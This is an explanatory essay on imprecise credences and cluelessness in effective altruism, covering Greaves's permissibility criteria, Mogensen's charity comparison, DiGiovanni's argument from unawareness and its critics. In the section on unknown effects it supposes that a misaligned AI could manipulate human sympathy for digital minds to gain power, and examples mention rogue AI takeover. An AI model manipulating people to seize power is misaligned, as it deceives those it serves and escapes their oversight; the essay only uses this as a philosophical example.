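Suppose you have watched one coin land a hundred times, with heads about half the time, and you know nothing about a second coin, which may be biased either way. If you have to give a single credence that the next toss will land heads, the natural answer is 1/2 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses such a pair to explain Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence, meaning how far it favours one answer over another, and its weight, meaning how much of it there is. The balance is the same for both coins, but you have much more evidence about the first, and a credence of 1/2 in each case does not reflect that difference. With imprecise credences, your credence in heads can be 0.5 for the first coin and cover the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

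Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference shows in how you respond to new evidence. If you start by treating every possible bias of the unknown coin as equally likely, a single head raises your credence in another head from 1/2 to 2/3, while one more head from the familiar coin barely changes your credence for that coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this captures the difference, but points out that it cannot justify a preference for betting on the familiar coin, because both bets have the same expected value.

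A coin has two sides, which makes 1/2 look like a natural credence in heads. Adam Elga, who argues that credences must be precise, devised an example without any such starting point. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No number seems right, even as a neutral choice, for your credence that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga (2010), in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, quotes Joyce's answer to this kind of evidence, which is to "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". Joyce argues partly that human minds are not so exact, but mainly that the evidence does not justify exactness, however clever the person evaluating it.

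Levi distinguished people who have an exact credence but cannot put it into words from people whose belief is indeterminate, meaning that they have no exact credence. The first group only need to examine themselves more carefully. Levi thought indeterminate belief was the interesting case, and it is the one that matters for complex cluelessness. A bednet donor who knew her own mind perfectly would still not know how to weigh the arguments about population against those about politics.

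Philosophers represent such a state of belief by a set of probability functions, which Bas van Fraassen named a representor. Each function gives a precise probability to every claim the person has a view about. If R is the representor, the person's credence in a claim X is the set of values

{p(X) : p is in R}

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the representor to a committee that represents one person's beliefs, with each member holding precise opinions. When the person learns something, every member updates in the usual way. Repeated tosses of the unknown coin would normally bring the members' opinions closer together, but nobody can observe repeated trials of effects that take centuries.

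A representor contains more information than the ranges of its credences. Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The credence that a marble drawn at random is blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the credence that it is yellow. But the two credences add up to 2/3 on every function in the representor, which can't be worked out from their ranges alone. The ranges also leave out how options compare. A bet on blue has a wide range of expected values, and so does the same bet with a free dollar added, yet the bet with the dollar is better on every function.

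The bednet donation with invented numbers shows how a ranking can disappear. Its expected value was 20p − 9, where p is the credence that the indirect effects are good. If p ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected value ranges from −3 to +3, so donating is better than not donating on some credence functions and worse on others. If p ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected value ranges from +1 to +5, so donating is better on all of them. Imprecision therefore removes a ranking only if the range includes values on both sides of the point where the answer changes, here 0.45.

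Elliott's *How to Read a Representor* describes two prominent interpretations of the set of functions. On one, each function is one way of making the person's vague beliefs fully precise. On the other, the set represents only the comparisons of confidence on which all the functions agree. Neither interpretation treats one function as the person's real opinion and the others as mistakes.

### Greaves's three criteria

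Maximising expected value gives one instruction for each function, so a person with imprecise credences needs a further rule for when the instructions conflict. An invented example helps to compare the candidates. Someone can do safety work inside an AI company (option A), campaign for a pause in AI development (option B), or do neither (option C). The representor contains just two functions, which give these expected values:

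| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: safety work inside an AI company | +10 | −8 |
| B: campaigning for a pause | −8 | +10 |
| C: neither | 0 | 0 |

Function 1 might suit someone who thinks researchers inside a company make its systems safer and a pause would help developers who are less careful. Function 2 might suit someone who thinks these researchers mainly help the company move faster and a pause would buy time. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't estimate the merits of either kind of work.

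In *Cluelessness*, Greaves compares three criteria of permissibility:

- **Liberal.** An act is permissible unless some single alternative has higher expected value on every function.
- **Restrictive.** An act is permissible only if no alternative has higher expected value on any function. It must be the best option, or tied for best, on all of them.
- **Supervaluational.** An act is determinately permissible if it is best on every function, and determinately impermissible if it is best on none. Otherwise there is no fact about whether it is permissible.

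The word "liberal" is used for two different rules. Greaves's liberal criterion in the paper is what most later writers call the maximality rule. In slides for a talk on the same argument, Greaves uses "liberal" for a stricter rule, on which an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function. Andreas Mogensen also calls this stricter rule "liberal", but it is usually called E-admissibility and goes back to Levi.

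The first clause of the supervaluational criterion appears to contain a slip in the manuscript of the paper. As written, an act is determinately permissible if no alternative beats it on every function, which repeats the liberal criterion. Greaves cannot mean this, because option C would then be both determinately permissible and determinately impermissible. Neither A nor B beats C on both functions, so C would satisfy the first clause, but on each function one or the other beats C, so C would also satisfy the second. The slides have the consistent version given in the list above, which is the only one that fits Greaves's discussion.

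The rules give these verdicts on the example:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality (Greaves's liberal criterion) | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| E-admissibility | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Restrictive | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Supervaluational | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Impermissible |

Maximality permits all three options because no single alternative beats any of them on both functions. A beats C on function 1 but loses to it on function 2, while B loses to C on function 1 but beats it on function 2.

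Greaves tests the criteria by asking which would explain the discomfort that would-be donors feel. Under the liberal criterion, a clueless person may choose any of the options she is clueless about, so she has to pick arbitrarily. Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to choose either, also faces an arbitrary choice. Most people in its position would take one of the piles without unease, so the need to choose arbitrarily cannot fully explain the donors' discomfort.

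The restrictive criterion makes every option wrong. Moral dilemmas are often painful, usually because every option involves something terrible, such as killing or letting a disaster happen, but giving to a charity need not. If all the options are equally impermissible and there is no more to say, the person may as well pick one, and is again in much the same position as the ass.

The supervaluational criterion takes its name from a theory of vague language. The theory treats it as indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, because some reasonable ways of making the word "bald" exact count him as bald and others do not. On the criterion, it is likewise indeterminate which of the options the person is clueless about are permissible. She wants to do something permissible and has to choose, but there is no settled fact about permissibility that her choice could match. Greaves thinks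 this comes closest to capturing the discomfort people feel, because "indeterminate" is arguably not a moral status that the options share, the way "permissible" might be.

Greaves offers this tentatively. Robbie Williams has argued that knowing an act is indeterminately permissible is not enough to produce such discomfort. In the slides, Greaves also considers an explanation that keeps precise credences, on which the evidence allows many credence functions and people are uneasy because something important depends on an arbitrary choice between them. She adds that if people have no reason to feel clueless about careers and diets, the liberal or restrictive criterion may be right. A feeling is weak evidence for a theory of permissibility, since a correct theory might imply that the feeling is misplaced. The supervaluational criterion doesn't clearly support cautious donors either, because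 in the example it makes C, the option of holding back, determinately impermissible.

### No preference and equal value

Greaves's comparison with Buridan's ass leaves out a difference that the maximality rule can capture. The ass knows that the piles of hay are equally good, while a person choosing between A and B does not know that A and B are. The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls the first case indifference, which comes from judging two things equally preferable, and the second indecision, which involves no such judgement.

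To see the difference, suppose the company offers better working conditions. The improved option, A⁺, is better than A by exactly one unit on both functions.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ | +11 | −7 |
| B | −8 | +10 |

If A and B had been equally good, like the two bales of hay for Buridan's ass, A⁺ would be better than B. But A⁺ is still better than B on function 1 and worse on function 2, so neither is preferred. A would have to improve by more than 18 units to be better than B on both functions, and by more than 8 to be better than C on both.

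This also answers the objection that "no preference" is an empty label because people must choose something, and their choice shows what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incomparable options behave differently from equal ones. Someone who would take either A or B, and would still take either if A were slightly better, is not indifferent between them.

Some options can still be ranked. A⁺ is better than A on both functions, so anyone who can choose A⁺ should not choose A, even though B remains permissible. Similarly, a person who is clueless about whether to work at a company or campaign may still have good reason to avoid a worse version of either. This reasoning requires one version to be better on every function, and many apparent improvements are not. Doubling all of A's effects, for example, changes its values to +20 and −16, which is better on function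 1 but worse on function 2, so greater scale does not help someone who is unsure whether A does more good than harm.

### Two charities

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) uses the maximality rule to question one of the most confident judgements in effective altruism. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that arranges special experiences for critically ill children. In 2013 Make-A-Wish arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. A donation covered the city's costs of about $105,000. The average wish costs about $7,500.

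An insecticide-treated net costs about $4.50 to buy and distribute. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation spent an average of about $4,480 to save the life of a child under five. Counting its other benefits, the foundation did as much good as saving such a life for every $757 to $3,197 it spent. At $4.50 per net and $4,480 per life, an average wish costs as much as buying and distributing 1,700 nets or saving one and a half children's lives, and Miles Scott's day cost as much as saving 23.

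Peter Singer thinks comparisons like this show where an effective altruist should give. Theron Pummer and Joe Horton argue that even if giving is optional, people who do give ought to choose the charity that does the most good, unless they have special reasons for choosing another. Mogensen does not dispute the cost estimates, but he argues that they do not settle where to give, even for someone who cares only about the impartial good. His argument has four premises.

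1. The person ranks acts by the value of all their consequences, with no discount for consequences that come later.
2. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from possible effects on the distant future.
3. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that a rational person has imprecise credences about them. Her representor is so spread out that at least one function in it gives the donation to Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
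4. She prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected value on every function in her representor.

So she need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. She need not prefer Make-A-Wish either, since the nets have higher expected value under other credence functions. If these are her only options, both are permissible.

The second premise depends on how much is at stake in the distant future. Mogensen cites a calculation by Bostrom, who assumed that the value of the future is the total welfare in it. On a conservative estimate of how many people might live, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth at least a hundred million (10⁸) lives, so the future is worth about 10⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 10¹⁶ lives. An increase of 10⁻¹⁶ in the risk of extinction would then cancel out the benefit of saving one child. Nobody can say whether giving out nets raises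 or lowers the risk by that much.

For the third premise, Mogensen adds evidence to Greaves's doubts about bednets and population. Many studies find that births fall enough to offset the deaths averted, while others find that they fall by less than one for each death averted. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses. Even if they agreed, a larger population could change the risk of extinction by affecting the environment or innovation.

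People also disagree about whether a larger population is good in itself. Judging populations by their average welfare avoids counting extra people as a benefit, but it implies the unattractive Sadistic Conclusion. Adding a few lives of pure suffering could count as better than adding many lives that are well worth living but below the average, because the few can lower the average less.

Mogensen uses "Naïve Response" for the view that a donor should simply assign probabilities to the long-run effects and maximise expected value. He follows the economist Frank Knight in distinguishing risk, where probabilities are available, from uncertainty, where the evidence does not justify precise ones.

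A reader in a 2019 online discussion, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, asked whether altruists should therefore be indifferent between all actions. By Mogensen's definition they should not, because indifference requires two acts to have equal expected value on every function. A donor who is indifferent between the two charities would switch to Make-A-Wish if it offered one extra wish for the same money, but a clueless donor has no such reason to switch. Cheaper nets would not settle the choice either, because the same donation would buy more nets, which is worse on any function where nets are harmful in expectation.

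### Why maximality, and how far the argument reaches

According to the third premise, the functions in the representor disagree about which option is better, and according to the fourth, this disagreement leaves the options unranked. Mogensen's main reason for the maximality rule is that other rules can rank A above B even when some function in the representor ranks B above A, and such a ranking must come from something other than the person's beliefs and values.

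He admits that the rule has faults. It can permit an option that is not best on any function, such as option C in the invented example. E-admissibility avoids this, but it cannot be applied by comparing options two at a time. C is permissible when A is the only alternative, because C is better on function 2, and when B is the only alternative, because C is better on function 1. It becomes impermissible only when both A and B are available, although it compares no worse with either than before. Mogensen counts this against E-admissibility, but someone who thinks that a choice should make sense on at least one view of the evidence will find it reasonable.

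Mogensen also appeals to an experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed, which uses an urn like the one described above. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known probability of 1/3, than on blue. They would also rather bet on "blue or yellow", with a known probability of 2/3, than on "red or yellow". No single probability function supports both preferences, because the first requires blue to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. Mogensen argues that maximality allows this pattern and E-admissibility does not. The argument is weaker than it looks, because each choice is between two bets, and the rules always agree when only two options are available, as he says later in the paper. E-admissibility conflicts with the pattern only if one function has to justify both choices.

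Another fault of maximality is that a person who follows it may turn down two bets in a row that would together have guaranteed a profit. Some philosophers treat this as a reason to insist on precise credences. A rule that judges each act by its lowest expected value can avoid this result, but Mogensen thinks rationality cannot require such pessimism. He knows of no rule that is better overall, and concludes only that nobody can rule maximality out.

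The third premise is the most open to doubt. Mogensen cannot prove that a rational person's credences must be spread so widely, because philosophers lack a workable theory of how wide a range given evidence justifies. Roger White suggested that credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, but Joyce found a counterexample. Suppose a coin comes from an urn in which every coin biased towards grey has a partner with the opposite bias towards black. The coin's chance of landing grey could be almost anything, but the matching pairs justify a credence of exactly 1/2. People may also be unable to tell exactly what their evidence is. Mogensen therefore relies on intuition, which he thinks is strong enough that anyone who denies it should argue against it. The premise is modest, since a single function that favours Make-A-Wish is enough, and tiny differences in the risk of extinction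 decide the result of such calculations. But a critic can object that one extreme function should not block a ranking that all the others support.

The conclusion is also limited to a choice between two charities, and adding a third option can change it. A and B are both permissible when they are the only options, but A becomes impermissible once A⁺ is available. Similarly, Make-A-Wish might become impermissible if another charity were better on every function. Mogensen conjectures that the other health charities GiveWell recommends will not make it impermissible, because nobody knows their long-run effects either.

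With more options, the choice of rule matters too. Suppose that a function ranks Make-A-Wish above bednets because it assigns great expected harm to population growth. It would probably rank a family planning charity higher still. If every function that ranks Make-A-Wish above bednets ranks some such alternative even higher, then E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish, while maximality may still permit it. Mogensen leaves open whether suitable alternatives exist, since a family planning programme could also fail or have bad side effects.

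Mogensen considers a possible way out, which is giving to projects aimed directly at the distant future, such as warning people about the dangers of AI or synthetic biology. He doubts that such giving will turn out to be required, because there is no good evidence that these projects achieve their ultimate aims and nobody can observe the results in time. He calls for more study and does not claim that giving to them is impermissible or that other uses of the money would be better.

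Mogensen does not recommend giving to Make-A-Wish either. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are correct, but he cannot find a decision theory that supports them, gives the distant future its full weight and accounts for the depth of the uncertainty. He compares himself to a philosopher who keeps a belief despite having no good answer to a sceptical argument against it, and concedes that people who already doubt these priorities will not share his confidence.

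## The argument from consequences nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor has imprecise credences about possibilities she can name, such as population growth or human extinction. Bostrom was worried about considerations that nobody has thought of yet. A representor does not obviously cover those, because each function in it gives probabilities only to claims the person has a view about. Philosophers say that someone has unawareness if they cannot list some of an action's possible consequences, or can describe them only very coarsely. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that unawareness leaves impartial altruists with no justification for preferring any action to any other.

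### Why probability models need a complete list

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account at the time of the decision, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A person can therefore be unaware of a possibility because she has forgotten it, as well as because the science is missing. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the main alternative was to import coal. The choice was probably correct, but nobody making it thought about the climate, which was one of the best reasons to choose hydropower.

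In another of their examples, a conservationist in 1920s Australia can release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, or go on uprooting the plants by hand. Her table has one column for "the moth eats the pear" and one for "it does not". Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the moth is worth 10 if it eats the pear and −1 if it does not, and that uprooting is worth 0. If her credence that it will eat the pear is 0.7, releasing it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7.

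Then a colleague points out that the moth might eat native plants instead. The two columns covered every logical possibility, but one of them lumped a harmless failure together with an ecological disaster. If the disaster is worth −40 and q is the credence in it, releasing the moth has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 − (0.3 − q) × 1 − q × 40 = 6.7 − 39q

This is positive only if q is below about 0.17. (The real moth wiped out the cactus, but some other imported predators in Australia did great damage.)

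The usual rule for changing one's mind does not supply a value for q. A Bayesian who learns that E is true replaces her credence in X with her earlier credence in X given E, which requires her to have had credences about both. The conservationist had none about moths eating native plants. Roussos (2024) writes in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer to a completely new possibility. Under a partial proposal called Reverse Bayesianism, people keep the ratios between their old credences. The conservationist would then keep 0.7 and 0.3 for her two original columns, but q could still be anything from 0 to 0.3. Roussos also discusses counterexamples by Anna Mahtani in which the ratios should change. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether any version of "hold fixed what the discovery does not affect" works for new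 possibilities, and they conclude that there are hardly any general rules.

People can still expect to discover new possibilities without knowing what they will be. In a later talk, Stefánsson argued that there are surprisingly strict limits on how rational people can expect such discoveries to affect them. Roughly, if the conservationist foresees that whatever she learns about moths will make her less keen to release one, she should already be less keen.

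This suggests adding a "catch-all" column to the table for everything she has not thought of. Greaves and William MacAskill recommend this in their defence of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are especially important morally. They think that unawareness, much like ordinary ignorance, does not make it irrational to act on one's present estimates. But Roussos pointed out in a 2021 talk on unawareness and longtermism that the new column needs a value as well as a probability. To estimate that value, the conservationist can look at how earlier releases of insects turned out, but nobody has a record of actions whose effects on the whole future are known.

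### DiGiovanni's premises

DiGiovanni set out his argument in June 2025 in a sequence of four posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. He restated it in June 2026 in a post that shares its main title with Greaves's paper, *Cluelessness*. It concerns impartial preferences, meaning preferences for one action over another that rest only on an impartial comparison of their consequences. In the later version it has five parts:

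1. *Normative premise.* To justify an impartial preference for A over B, we must in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It is not enough that A seems good as a rule of thumb.
2. *Conceptual premise against precise values.* If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we should not represent how good each action is by a single expected value.
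3. *Conceptual premise against forced best guesses.* Nor should we always make ourselves say which action is better, even without using numbers.
4. *Empirical premise about formal models.* For any pair of actions, our understanding of the consequences is too coarse for explicit models to rank them.
5. *Empirical premise about informal reasoning.* It is also too coarse for intuition or rules of thumb to rank them.

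He concludes that we have no justification for an impartial preference between any two actions.

The premise against precise values depends on a difference between uncertainty and unawareness. Suppose B saves two more lives than A in one possible world, and A saves one more life than B in another world that is three times as likely. If the first world has probability p, A's expected advantage is 3p × 1 − p × 2 = p lives. A person can compare A and B this way without knowing which world is actual, because she knows what happens in each. But an impartial altruist cares about the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and "misaligned AI takes over" does not specify that. The description has no value until she fills in the details, which she could do in many ways.

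A defender of best guesses can say that her intuition favours one way of filling them in. DiGiovanni replies that the intuition is one more piece of evidence to weigh, and that she may not know how much weight it deserves. He argued against precise credences at greater length in an earlier essay, *Should you go with your best guess?*

For the premise about formal models, DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, calculates an expected value for every reasonable way of filling in the details. One action is better than another only if it comes out ahead on all of them, which is the maximality rule applied to coarse descriptions. His worked example is research on AI control, meaning safeguards that should keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have harmful aims. He considers who might eventually colonise space, and multiplies each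 change in probability by the value of that future. Here are two of his illustrative estimates:

| Future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, estimate 1 | Value, estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI colonises space | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans colonise space | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans colonise space | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
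| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The negative result comes from valuing a future run by benevolent humans at less than a third of one run by rogue AI. Many readers will think no reasonable estimate does this, but the sign also changes in another of his pairs, where the human future is worth 0.6 and the rogue AI's is worth nothing. It changes there because the research raises the risk of a rogue takeover by half a percentage point, when it was meant to lower it by that much. He calls the inputs wild guesses. The examples show how the sign could depend on the details, but leave open whether a careful person would have to take all these estimates seriously.

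He thinks making the categories finer doesn't help much. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 categories. Each needs a probability and a value, and each still contains futures nobody has thought of.

The premise about informal reasoning must not rule out confidence in everyday judgements. DiGiovanni thinks a person can be confident that a sandwich will not kill her, because she understands roughly how sandwiches affect people and has eaten many of them. Judgements about the whole future have neither kind of support. Skilled forecasters predict political events well without listing every way they might happen, but he argues that the surprises in their field are mostly variations on familiar causes, while the long-run future may depend on things nobody has experienced, such as space colonisation or superintelligence.

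The conclusion does not imply that all actions are equally good, or that unknown effects are mostly harmful. Nor does it support inaction, since doing nothing also has long-run effects. People can still choose on other grounds, such as honesty, compassion or love for their families. A researcher may therefore keep working on AI safety, but she could not justify the work by saying that it makes the world as a whole better, in expectation, than something else she might do.

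### Unknown effects and past reversals

If unknown effects are as likely to help as to harm, they might cancel out in expectation, as the matching stories did in Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road. DiGiovanni denies this, using the example of a campaign for the welfare of digital minds, future AI systems that might have feelings. The campaigners at first assume that the campaign's unknown effects are worth nothing on balance. They then discover that a misaligned AI could exploit people's sympathy to gain power. This discovery matters in itself, but it is also evidence about what else they have missed. There may be more dangers like it, or perhaps people tend to notice dangers first, in which case the remaining unknown effects are better than average. It would be a coincidence if these two possibilities balanced exactly, so the campaigners can no longer assume that the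 unknown effects cancel out.

A precise Bayesian could accept all this and still think that the unknown effects cancelled before the discovery, because she expected her estimate to change but thought it as likely to rise as to fall. DiGiovanni's better point is that altruists are never in that position, because they have already made many such discoveries and know that their ideas are not a random sample of the possibilities. People notice hypotheses that interest them, and communities pass on the concerns of their early members. These biases could favour a project or count against it, and nobody knows by how much.

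He also argues that altruists today are probably missing considerations that would change whether their work does good or harm, because earlier altruists kept missing them. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. More recently, people who warned about the dangers of AI may have encouraged others to found companies that build it. Technological progress seemed good for humanity until some people began to worry that it would bring dangerous AI sooner.

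Like Bostrom's ladders, this argument gives reason to doubt the current answer but not to accept the opposite one. Its examples are also a biased sample, because people remember reversals better than considerations that left their plans unchanged. Even an unbiased sample would not show that credences about the far future must be imprecise. Someone could follow Bostrom's advice to respond less strongly to each new argument, and reduce an estimate of +10 to +2. The estimate would still be positive, and DiGiovanni needs his conceptual premises to explain why no such number is justified.

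### Objections to the normative premise

David Thorstad and Mogensen suggest that clueless people can rely on simple heuristics without comparing expected values. DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic justifies an impartial preference only if we have some reason to think it leads to better consequences overall. Brian Tomasik, for example, suggests that an altruist in 1800 would have done well to promote peace and wisdom, and that these may still be good aims. DiGiovanni accepts that promoting peace and wisdom was probably good for people over the next two centuries, but thinks this is weak evidence about the effects on all sentient beings over the whole future.

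A blunter objection is that in some cases one action is obviously impartially better than another, so at least one of the premises must be false, even if nobody can say which. Mogensen took a similar attitude to effective altruists' priorities. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can simply see which action has the better total consequences, because that judgement depends on judgements about the consequences themselves, which are in doubt. His answer is persuasive for a choice between two charities whose effects will spread over centuries, but less so for an imaginary case in which the consequences are stipulated.

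Some critics thought DiGiovanni was asking people to copy a being who knows far more than they do. An idealised self might be able to predict a coin toss and would then bet on the winning side, while an ordinary person might do better not to bet. In clarifications published in September 2026, DiGiovanni explained that the premise does not require knowing the idealised self's answer, which makes it much less demanding. Suppose a bet on heads wins or loses 1. The idealised self would value it at either +1 or −1, and someone with equal reason to expect each should value it at 0. That person should prefer a sure gain of 0.1 to the bet, although the idealised self would never choose the sure gain over betting on the winning side.

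Several people had also pointed to impartial reasons that survive the argument, for example that a donation will save a child's life. DiGiovanni does not deny that this is a reason, but he denies that the *balance* of reasons favours the donation, because there are other weighty reasons on both sides and no clear way to compare them. A critic can still ask why an impartial person must weigh everything together before she can prefer anything. Treating every child's life as equally important is one kind of impartiality, and it does not obviously require judging the whole history of the universe. Bracketing, the proposal that people set aside the effects they are clueless about, is an attempt to turn that thought into a rule.

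### When understanding becomes too coarse

In August 2026 Jim Buhler raised a different question in a short story about a train. Its passengers want to go as far as they can without entering "Arbitraryland", where people hold impartial preferences that are no better justified than the opposite ones. Each station represents a decision, and the passengers assume for the sake of argument that human extinction would be bad.

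The journey begins with a button that is certain to make humanity vanish. Nearly everyone agrees they can justify not pressing it. At the next station, a superintelligent AI that hates humanity is about to try to kill everyone. Stopping it seems right, though there is a small chance that people would survive the attack and become more careful afterwards. Later stations have weaker attackers, such as a group of bioengineers or the leaders of the nuclear powers. Humanity is more likely to survive these attacks, so it is more plausible that a failed one would reduce the danger in the long run. Buhler compares this to how putting out small forest fires can make later ones worse.

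The first station that resembles a real decision is whether to try to persuade the American government to take existential risks from nuclear weapons more seriously. Success might make nuclear war less likely, but it might also draw attention away from AI, or make the government more worried about Russia and readier to retaliate. The passenger who explains all this to the newcomer always gets off well before that point, though she cannot say exactly where the border is.

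The story separates two claims. The first is that no impartial preference could be justified in any imaginable situation. The extinction button refutes this claim, which DiGiovanni did not mean to defend. The second is that people today are never, or almost never, in a situation where such a preference is justified. DiGiovanni holds that our understanding is too coarse to justify a preference when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. His September clarifications add that decisions about the whole future differ from everyday ones only in degree.

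A distinction can be real even if its border is vague. But a claim about *every* pair of actions needs more support than a few difficult cases, since one counterexample would refute it. The best counterexamples may be pairs of actions that hardly differ, such as helping the old lady on Monday or on Tuesday, where a slight foreseeable benefit could justify an impartial preference. Such a counterexample would have little practical use, because donors and researchers usually choose between actions whose long-run effects differ in many ways.

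### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

Some new considerations follow from facts a person already knows. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef often eat more chicken, and that chickens provide much less meat per animal and spend more days in bad conditions per calorie. She may still not have noticed that a campaign against beef could therefore increase farm animal suffering. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, uses a similar example to argue that unawareness is a lack of thinking time. An ideal Bayesian would immediately see everything that follows from what she knows, but real people need time to work it out.

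If so, it may be possible to estimate how likely further thought is to reverse a conclusion. Let v be a person's current estimate of how much better A is than B. West assumes that she cannot predict whether further thought will raise or lower v, because she should already have allowed for any change she can foresee. Let R be the average of the squared difference between v and the estimate she would reach after unlimited reflection. A general result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then gives

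P(reversal) ≤ 1 / [1 + (|v| / √R)²]

The chance of a reversal is at most 50 percent if v equals √R, at most 10 percent if v is three times √R, and at most about 1 percent if v is ten times √R. A person can keep thinking until that limit is low enough for her.

She also has to estimate R. West suggests basing this on how much her estimate has moved so far, and assumes that people usually think of the considerations they regard as most important first. That assumption is more doubtful. West defends it on the grounds that there seem to be few convincing cases in which altruists thought hard about a question and still missed a decisive implication of facts they already had. In the better-known reversals, they lacked the facts.

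Stockfish, a leading chess program, is a working example. It searches a position for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing, and stops once the choice has settled. Pedro Afonso objected in a comment that such methods work because chess positions resemble the many games on which programmers have tested them, and the far future may not resemble anything before it. West replied that the inequality holds regardless, but agreed that some scepticism about estimates of R is reasonable.

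West acknowledges that a person's information may be poor and that R may be large. Even a small R would not answer DiGiovanni, though, because the calculation starts from a single v. Someone whose expected values range from −8 to +10 has no such number, and thinking further about the same facts may not provide one. DiGiovanni also argues in the clarifications that even if people ignored every hypothesis they had not thought of, the ones they had thought of would still be too coarse to evaluate. West has shown how someone with precise estimates can handle one source of unawareness, but this does not affect the dispute over the conceptual premises.

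### The competition of August 2026

The Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, invited people to respond to the argument. Entrants could challenge a premise, argue that the conclusion does not follow, or accept it and propose what an impartial altruist should do. The organisers offered small prizes for the best essays and comments, and up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry. To win that, an essay had to offer an original solution as promising as the existing ones, or an objection that gave impartial altruists real grounds to reject the conclusion. Selected entries appeared during the forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August.

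The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic Ventures, the grantmaker that paid for the prizes. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition received 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay on what follows when further options become available. Magnus Vinding, who proposed that justification comes in degrees, shared second place with a pseudonymous author who defended a form of bracketing. The judges saw promise in these approaches but had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award the $50,000 prize, which the organisers left open.

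The decision is some evidence that nobody has a quick refutation, since many people tried and the judges knew the subject well. It is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because all three judges had helped to develop the case for cluelessness and one was judging criticism of his own work. Entrants also had only a few weeks, and an essay could identify a real weakness without meeting the standard for the large prize. DiGiovanni had written in June that he was still relatively confused about the normative premise and the premise against forced best guesses, and that he expected new criticism of those two to be the most useful.

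## The case for acting on a best estimate

Many philosophers think a rational person must always have a precise credence. On the orthodox Bayesian view, she assigns one probability to each claim, however little confidence she has in the number, and chooses the option with the highest expected value, so she always has an answer. In the bednet example, which used invented numbers, donating was worth 20p − 9, where p is the donor's credence that the indirect effects are good. She should donate if p is 0.5 but not if it is 0.4.

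### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person has precise credences about everything, even about what a stranger will pull out of a bag after pulling out toothpaste and a jellyfish. He grants that the evidence in that case seems too unspecific to support any particular number, but he objects that nobody has a good account of how people without precise credences should act.

Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other:

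- **Bet A.** You lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B.** You win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know from the start that both offers are coming and that your opinion about the rain will not change in between, and you care only about money. Taking both bets leaves you $5 ahead whether or not it rains, because you win one and lose the other, while refusing both gets you nothing. You don't have to take both, since someone almost sure of rain does better with B alone. But Elga thinks any rational person will take at least one.

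Anyone with a precise credence does so. If p is the credence in rain, then

EV(A) = 15 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 15 − 25p

EV(B) = 15 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and bet B if p is above 0.4, so at least one is worth taking whatever p is. If your credence in rain spans the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A falls from +12.5 to −5 as p rises, while that of B rises from −7.5 to +10. The maximality rule makes each bet optional when it is offered, so you may refuse A and then refuse B, passing up a certain $5.

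One repair Elga considers is to evaluate every bet by the midpoint of your range, here 0.45. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you, and an exact price is no easier to justify than an exact credence. Another is to say that refusing A narrows your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so you then accept B. Elga objects that, by the same logic, a man who puts on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, even though what he wears is no evidence about the weather.

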